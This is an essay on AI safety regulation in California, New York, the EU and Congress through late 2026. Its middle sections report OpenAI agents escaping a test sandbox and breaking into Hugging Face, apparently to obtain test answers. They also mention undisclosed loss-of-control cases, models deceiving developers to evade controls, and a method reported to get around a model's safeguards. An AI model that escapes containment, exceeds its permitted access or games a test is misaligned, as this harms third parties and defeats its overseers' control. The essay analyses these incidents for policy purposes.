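State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and create a way to shut it down completely. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards.

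Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. He dropped the proposed separate state agency for frontier models, removed the threat of perjury charges and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

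That objection doesn't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with large revenues, so it is at least as narrow. The more obvious difference is that it requires much less of developers.

After his veto, Newsom set up an expert working group to advise him, and its final report in June 2025 emphasized transparency and reporting. Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month to match the report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The claim predicts this kind of deliberation when the public is uneasy but not alarmed. However, agreement was easier before the bill had much in it. The state senate approved an earlier version by 37 votes to 0 but the final one by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

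### What opposition removed

Opponents won further changes in the last weeks before SB 53 passed. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions and calls the result "very light-touch". The table compares SB 53 with its earlier draft and with SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, before the final changes | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
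|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Large developers with revenue above $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million |
| Limit on releasing models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | None |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
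| Incidents to report | Within 72 hours, including some that did no harm | More kinds of incident that did no harm | Within 15 days, mostly after actual harm |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who could update the definitions | The new board | The attorney general | The legislature, advised by a state department |

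Under SB 1047, the largest fine for the cheapest covered model would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a second. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million regardless of the model's size. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's full duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

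Anthropic, labor unions and AI safety groups supported SB 53. Several technology trade groups opposed it or demanded amendments. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks. The final law adopts this idea narrowly, allowing the state to accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents.

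Besides publishing and following a safety framework, large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. About every three months, large developers must also give the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially false statements about any of this, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

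SB 53 also prohibits companies from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a violation. This may be its most useful part, because employees can see things that companies don't publish, such as a training run that continued despite a warning. But the protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, and the final changes to the bill excluded contractors.

### The incident the law missed

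In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment while the company was testing how well they could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

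SB 53 covers models that carry out cyberattacks or evade their developer's control, but KQED reported that it didn't require OpenAI to report this incident. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Other damage must be reported if it results from a catastrophic risk, but access to five datasets was probably far too little to qualify.

Only one of the law's categories requires no harm. It covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but excludes behavior during tests designed to produce such deception. KQED interprets this exception as covering OpenAI's test. A court might disagree, because the test measured hacking skill, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI. The state would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

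One of the final concessions had made certain types of incident reportable only if they caused harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not list those types, but the earlier wording might have covered the Hugging Face attack. If so, the bill's opponents removed a duty that would have mattered ten months later. The attack revealed a serious danger but did little damage, and a reporting system is most useful in such cases.

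A month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet tougher cybersecurity standards. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. The change fits the idea that frightened developers ask for rules, but OpenAI was frightened by an accident rather than by years of mild public concern.

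### Whether developers follow their own rules

Before SB 53, nobody could fine a developer for ignoring its own safety framework. Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and then broke it by releasing a coding model, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. SB 53 made such promises binding from January 2026.

The first public accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping its safety commitments (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classified the model as a High cybersecurity risk. The dispute was partly about wording, because OpenAI said its framework required extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

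The Midas Project made a broader accusation in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. OpenAI promised in it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to give each a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

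OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer framework, which it wrote for the law, as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. Either the newer framework is binding and OpenAI seems to have left out an assessment of the danger behind the Hugging Face attack, or it isn't binding and added little to OpenAI's existing practice.

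Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said of developers under SB 53, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer that makes precise promises gives the state something to enforce, so its lawyers may well prefer vague ones. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control, the same releases would have been much harder to challenge.

### California's official response

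California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

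On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company ignored signs that its agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

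The older laws give the state stronger remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, so three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Under the laws Bonta used, a judge can also order OpenAI to change how it develops models and to give up profits. The fines are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted eighty incidents against two defendants, the fines would total $400,000. If it instead counted every customer OpenAI had misled, a million customers would allow fines of up to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

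The investigation also produced information the public didn't have. OpenAI told the state about more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during tests, and Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27. Some of the undisclosed cases may have been minor. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so voters can't tell how many the state already knew about.

### New York copied the weaker version

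New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, lost many of the same provisions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish and follow safety frameworks. It does not ban releasing dangerous models, and its largest fines are $1 million and $3 million. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, a stricter deadline than California's. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, so it did not bind any developer during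 this period.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. Similar laws are easier for companies to follow and harder for them to attack as a patchwork. But states that copy a law can also copy the concessions in it. California cut its largest fine from $10 million to $1 million to satisfy opponents, and New York ended up with the same figure for a first violation.

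### Europe's stricter law

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws with powers close to those of SB 1047. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based. All providers must document how they built the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

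The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model for testing and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added some. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which worried about falling behind American companies, proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. The compromise in December kept binding duties but applied the strictest ones only to the most capable models.

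The EU then introduced the rules slowly. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. A code of practice explaining how to comply was due in May 2025 and came out in July, less than a month before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

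In November 2025 the Commission proposed a longer delay for another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit decisions. These rules would begin as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026, and later still for AI in some regulated products. The proposal left the main duties for frontier developers in place, although it is often described as a retreat from the whole Act. For most of this period, the EU therefore had strict rules that it could not yet enforce with fines.

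### Washington tries to override the states

The federal government had a disclosure rule before any state did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The rule lasted less than 15 months, because a new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. The California Department of Justice had argued against it in several letters to Congress. The Federal Communications Commission then asked whether it could override state AI laws itself, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to the department's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes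 FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

After Congress again failed to preempt state AI laws, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he used other kinds of pressure. He told the Justice Department to set up a group to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money.

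The order also asked for a proposal to Congress, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that states no longer regulate AI development but be allowed to keep laws that protect children. SB 53 was still in force that summer, but Congress could override it at any time, and the law's text allows for this possibility.

The White House's preference for light rules lasted into the autumn. Kahn (2026) reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that Trump resisted calls for a slowdown. He did propose a safety framework, but it relied on companies to regulate themselves, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

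Yet the same administration imposed the strongest restriction of the period. Its June 12, 2026, order suspending Fable 5 also covered a second model, Mythos 5. The order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but the company couldn't comply without switching both models off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and didn't explain the national-security concern in detail. Anthropic believed officials had heard about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a demonstration the company reviewed, this method identified only a few minor, previously known software flaws.

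That account comes from the company that lost the sales, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls. Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. Three years of moderate concern had not produced one. Officials who needed to act quickly therefore had to choose between a disclosure law that gave them no power to block models and a broad order that cut off hospitals as well as hackers.

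### Data centers, children and chatbots

Public unease had more influence on issues that affected people directly. According to Kahn, until September 2026 politicians mostly discussed data centers, electricity bills, jobs, education, mental health and discrimination when they debated AI at all.

Worried people could stop data centers because town councils and county boards decide whether to rezone land, and a few hundred angry residents can fill their meetings. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center after residents objected to its demand for water and power. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Officials from both parties publicly opposed projects. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a temporary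 statewide ban on large new data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

These fights probably do little to reduce catastrophic risk. A company that loses one site usually looks for another, and a local block applies equally to training a dangerous model and running a search engine. If computing capacity doubled every year and opposition kept it 10% below what companies planned, they would reach any given level only about eight weeks late. They could avoid even that delay in training by taking capacity from other services.

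Children's use of chatbots was the other main subject of these laws. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). One of them, SB 243, regulates companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine.

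The same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would effectively keep children from using chatbots at all. Its supporters had called unsafe companion chatbots "a reckless social experiment on the most vulnerable users" (quoted in Kelley Drye, 2025).

SB 243 is tougher than SB 53 in one way, because it lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 each. At that rate, 10,000 successful claims would cost a company $10 million or more. Only the attorney general can sue under the penalty section of SB 53, which addresses a larger but less familiar danger than SB 243 does.

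Child-safety laws do little directly to prevent catastrophe, because a chatbot that handles a suicidal teenager well may still help someone design a virus. They may help indirectly by giving state investigators practice with AI companies. Bonta pressed OpenAI about children's safety in September 2025, a year before he investigated the Hugging Face attack. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general began its own investigation of OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026), the coalition subpoenaed information about minors and elderly users, as well as deep-learning models and internal company policies.

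The coalition behind these measures also protected laws on catastrophic risk. It included parents' groups, artists, labor unions, state officials from both parties and conservatives who distrust large technology companies. In the Senate fight over a ban on state AI laws, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise because she thought it would leave children and musicians exposed. The ban would probably have blocked SB 53 too, though most of the people who defeated the ban weren't thinking about catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics.

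This protection is fragile because the White House has offered to spare child-safety laws, which gives many members of the coalition a reason to accept preemption of everything else. If they accept, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have to rely on voters who care about catastrophic risk for its own sake, and few voters rank it highly.

### First steps, or rules developers already followed

Supporters of SB 53 can point out that it turned voluntary promises into legal duties with little added burden. The legislature noted in the law that major developers already published safety frameworks, but that their reporting was inconsistent. xAI's behavior suggests that a promise alone was not enough. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law because SB 53 requires companies to write down what they will do. New York copied the law within months, and OpenAI went from lobbying against it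 to asking for more. A modest first law can make a stronger second one easier to pass, much as voluntary licensing of embryo research in Britain helped lead to a statute.

The case against SB 53 is that it mostly requires what the leading companies were already doing and lets them do less. It was in force when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February 2026, but it only required the company to publish and justify the change. OpenAI's August pause followed a framework that the company first published in 2023. Ignoring that framework might have violated SB 53, but a $1 million fine is trivial beside the cost of halting OpenAI's largest training runs, so the fine is unlikely to have been the reason for the pause.

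The second view fits the American evidence better. SB 53 probably improved what the state knows about developers and may have encouraged some employees to speak up, but there is no public example of it delaying a dangerous model. When California wanted to change OpenAI's behavior, it used laws written long before AI. Because SB 53 costs little, it doesn't have to achieve much to be useful, but it could still leave a large undershoot.

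It is also unclear whether moderate public concern was responsible for how these laws turned out. Europe passed a much stricter law during the same years, although Europeans were not obviously more frightened of AI than Americans. Who was in a position to object may explain more of the difference. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose taxes and jobs matter a great deal to its governor. Europe has only a few companies that hope to compete with them, and those companies' governments, especially France's, were among those that tried hardest to weaken the rules.

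## What happened when alarm rose in autumn 2026

Congress passed no law on frontier AI during the years of unease. In September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections, a researcher's resignation drew far more attention to AI catastrophe than earlier warnings had. A stable balance should recover from such a disturbance, so the next three months are a rare chance to see whether anything moved concern and regulation back toward the middle.

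### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned on September 8 in a series of posts on X. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had absorbed it but kept going because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

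The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon argued the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, and that they shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. He did not call the work fake, and he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His warning about Anthropic was therefore mostly a prediction of what competition would make it do later.

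He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss the warning as marketing. But he had worked there for only four months, so he had seen little of how its leaders make difficult decisions.

Several colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd given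 the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

These statements are good evidence of what senior staff believe, because the speakers still had jobs to lose, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified loss of control as the cause, the typical answer was 10%. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The estimates are too sensitive to wording to show whether the true figure is 10% or 1%.

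### Why this warning spread

Better-known people had said much the same before. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares how many views later resignation posts drew. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days and reached 169 million by September 13.

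Lichtenberg's main explanation is the backlash against data centers. In 2023 hardly anyone opposed them, but by September 2026 more than 70% of Americans opposed having one nearby, which meant many people were already angry with the industry. The timing only partly supports this explanation. Several pollsters found that opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026, just when Sharma resigned, yet Sharma's warning reached far fewer people.

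Two things had changed since then. First, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their hacking incidents over the summer. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* notes that the disclosures had already raised fears of models going rogue. They also gave people a concrete example of a danger that had previously sounded like fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues thought extinction warnings lacked such an example. The second change was the support from current staff. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found their replies more shocking than the resignation because former employees had made similar claims for years.

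Chance may have mattered as well. Lichtenberg describes "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true. Small differences in how often people share a post can then greatly change its reach. Suppose 1,000 people see a post and each round of readers passes it on to 90% as many new ones. It will reach about 10,000 people. If each round is instead 10% larger than the last, the post will reach about 150 million people after 100 rounds. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore a poor measure of how much more worried the public had become, and views also include people who scrolled past.

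### The bills in Congress

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". Dozens of AI bills were already before Congress, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The first effect of the alarm was to revive some of them.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates some companies' models. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Hawley welcomed the administration's informal testing but said he wanted a law to make sure it continued.

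Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were promoting the Frontier Act, which they had published as a draft in June. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks covering whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Pressure to strengthen the bill began before Coxon resigned. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language on containing models and for a committee to start amending the bill in September (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

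In California, the Frontier Act could limit regulation more than it adds to it. The state's SB 53 already requires developers to publish frameworks, so the federal duties would largely repeat existing ones, while California would be unable to pass anything stricter until about 2030. One safety group complained in June that the draft did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan said in September that the bill should "just be the start".

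A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. In June, officials had used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market, and the bill would give them a power designed for the purpose. But a switch helps only after someone notices a problem, and OpenAI's agents were active for about two and a half days during the Hugging Face attack.

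The strictest proposal came on September 23 from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause the development of advanced AI.

| Bill | Main requirement | Type of brake | Sponsors |
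|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | The Energy Department tests advanced AI | Testing | Republican and Democrat |
| Obernolte–Trahan (Frontier Act) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; state laws on AI development give way for three years | Disclosure, with preemption | Republican and Democrat |
| Lieu–Moran | Powerful models have a kill switch, and officials can order shutdowns | Power to shut models down | Democrat and Republican |
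| Sanders–Casar | Advanced development pauses, and nobody may build superintelligence | Pause and permanent ban | Independent allied with Democrats, and Democrat |

### Why Congress did not vote before the election

Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its upcoming six-week recess, which would last until after Election Day. He thought the companies' fears for humanity were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he told reporters on September 15, and he warned that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. He said he and President Trump were summoning AI executives to the White House.

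Trump went further in a September 14 post, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. His question is a reasonable challenge to critics who think the companies want regulation for their own benefit, but it is a poor argument that the danger is imaginary, since executives who really feared a catastrophe might well accept expensive rules.

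The Senate's leaders were less dismissive but no closer to a vote. The majority leader, John Thune, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on another bill, which they had not yet released. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any proposal to be ready for a vote in the time available. Several Republican senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at that week's policy lunch.

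Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing, but some of his colleagues disliked the preemption in the Frontier Act. Senator Maria Cantwell said she would oppose overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, as Solender points out, and a president can veto whatever passes. If one party holds 51 of the 100 seats and votes together, it needs nine senators from the other party to reach 60. To override a veto, it needs 16 senators from the other party to reach 67, as well as two-thirds of the House.

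### The United Nations and the courts

Executives also took their case to the UN. Sam Altman attended a Security Council meeting on AI on September 23, the day Sanders and Casar presented their ban. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) describes the companies' speeches to the UN as part of a wider effort to influence how governments control AI. The Council can adopt binding resolutions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, including China and the United States, whose president had just called the risk a hoax.

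On November 12 a group of nonprofits that included Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reports. The suit doesn't depend on action by Congress or the president. It relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

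A judge may hesitate to halt an industry over harm that has not happened yet. But even if the nonprofits' suit fails, it could add to the pressure that the subscribers' antitrust case already puts on executives to say less. Their calls for a slowdown could be used as evidence in the antitrust case, and if they keep building, the nonprofits could now use their warnings about the danger as well.

### The midterm elections

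Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. The result therefore didn't show which AI policy voters wanted, although it changed who would control that policy. Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion over the following days. Some investors may have expected stricter AI rules, but a change of control also affects taxes, trade and antitrust enforcement, so it's unclear how much of the sell-off reflected those expectations.

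Voters were much clearer about data centers, passing 46 of 47 measures restricting them, according to Giella in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Concern had become alarm in some places, with people acting on it and politicians starting to follow. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, from opposite parties, had both welcomed data centers to their states and then moved to pause or restrict them over the summer.

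The score of 46 out of 47 probably overstates how strongly the country as a whole felt, because opponents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are already strong. It also doesn't measure how many people would change their vote over the risk of extinction, since someone who votes against a data center may be thinking about their electricity bill.

### New plans for January

The election gave Democrats control of committees from January, and committees can investigate without 60 votes or a president's signature. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects Sanders to chair the Senate committee on health, education and labor, where he could hold hearings. Representative Jim Himes, who is set to lead the House Intelligence Committee, objected when Republicans excluded his committee from private interviews with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. He promised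 to pursue the matter in 2027. Such inquiries may come well before any new law.

On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only a president can formally declare one, so the speech had no legal effect, and no vote followed. He again called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, saying he would "rather be safe than sorry". He plans to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that the idea is gaining support among rising progressives such as Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan.

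Michigan's other Democratic senator, Elissa Slotkin, went nearly as far a few days later. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports that she called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China. Stopping the chip sales addresses Johnson's objection about losing the lead, since a pause at home would damage that lead less if China also had fewer chips.

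Slotkin also wants a bipartisan committee of both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, makes a similar proposal out of concern about AI that automates AI research. A single committee could avoid the delays that arise when several committees claim the same bill. But the atomic committee is also a warning, because critics accused it of being too close to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

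In the House, two Democrats and one Republican announced a more cautious project, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. George Whitesides, a Democratic co-founder, said that Washington too often treats the issue as a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*). Moran is the Republican member, so the sponsors of the kill-switch bill now have some organized support. But a caucus is a voluntary group and can't send a bill to the House for a vote.

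### What had become law by early December

None of the four bills had become law. Sanders's bill had not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and Newsweek reports that a range of AI bills, including kill-switch proposals, are still in committee. Any that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January will expire and have to be reintroduced.

Frontier developers still faced no federal law written to prevent an AI catastrophe. The election's new restrictions applied to data centers, and the main new limits on models were voluntary, such as Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model.

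From January the calendar will matter less, but the other obstacles will remain. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* that the likely veto could produce sensible, light rules, because Democrats will need a bill that Trump will sign. But the threat of a veto could also produce no law, if Democrats would rather campaign on a strict bill in 2028 than share credit for a weak one.

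### Four predictions

Doubters and defenders of the middle position expect different things to follow an alarm. Attention might fade before Congress acts, the system might settle on moderate rules or move toward a ban, or AI might become another partisan issue.

| Prediction | Evidence for it so far | Evidence against it so far | What would support it in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention fades | Congress let September pass without a vote, and most voters put other issues first | Senators were still making new proposals in December | Fewer hearings and bills, with no new law |
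| Moderate rules return | Three bills with sponsors from both parties, and a new House caucus | None of the bills passed | Congress passes one of them and demand for more then falls |
| Policy tips toward a ban | Sanders's bill, Slotkin's pause and the nonprofits' lawsuit | No vote on a pause, and a veto is likely | A pause bill gains Republican sponsors or passes one chamber |
| The parties split | Republican leaders' dismissal of the risk, and a wider gap in polls | Hawley, Moran and Obernolte sponsor safety bills | Votes on AI safety follow party lines |

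The evidence so far points most strongly to a party split, though the parties differ mainly over how far to go. Members of both parties have sponsored bills on testing, disclosure and shutdowns. The leading calls in Congress to pause or ban advanced AI come from Democrats and Sanders, while the president and the Speaker oppose even much milder rules. The division is less clear outside Congress. In September, Sanders appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

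Attention in Washington did not fade within three months. But new events kept renewing it, so it is impossible to know how long Coxon's warning alone would have sustained it. OpenAI's agents interacted with government websites in unexpected ways, and in November major outages disrupted banks, air travel and email. The administration said the outages were not a major coordinated cyberattack, and Trump said he wasn't worried, but Sanders cited them in his speech as a possible sign of worse to come.

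The evidence for moderate rules and for a ban consists mostly of proposals. Slotkin, a prominent new supporter of a pause, shows that some Democrats were moving toward stricter ideas, but Congress was no closer to passing a pause than in September. The rush to revive old bills fits the punctuated-equilibrium model better than the thermostat model, because demand for regulation was already high before politicians became more interested in acting.

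Three months is too short to choose between these predictions. The House was away for half of that time, and a bill on a subject this complicated would normally take much longer anyway. Suppose all four predictions started out equally likely, and the chance of no new law by December was 90% under fading attention, 80% under a return to moderate rules, 85% under a move toward a ban and 90% under a party split. The lack of a law would then leave each prediction with a probability between 23% and 26%, close to the 25% it started with. The predictions can also come true in sequence, since a party split could block a law until attention fades, or a bad accident could end the split.

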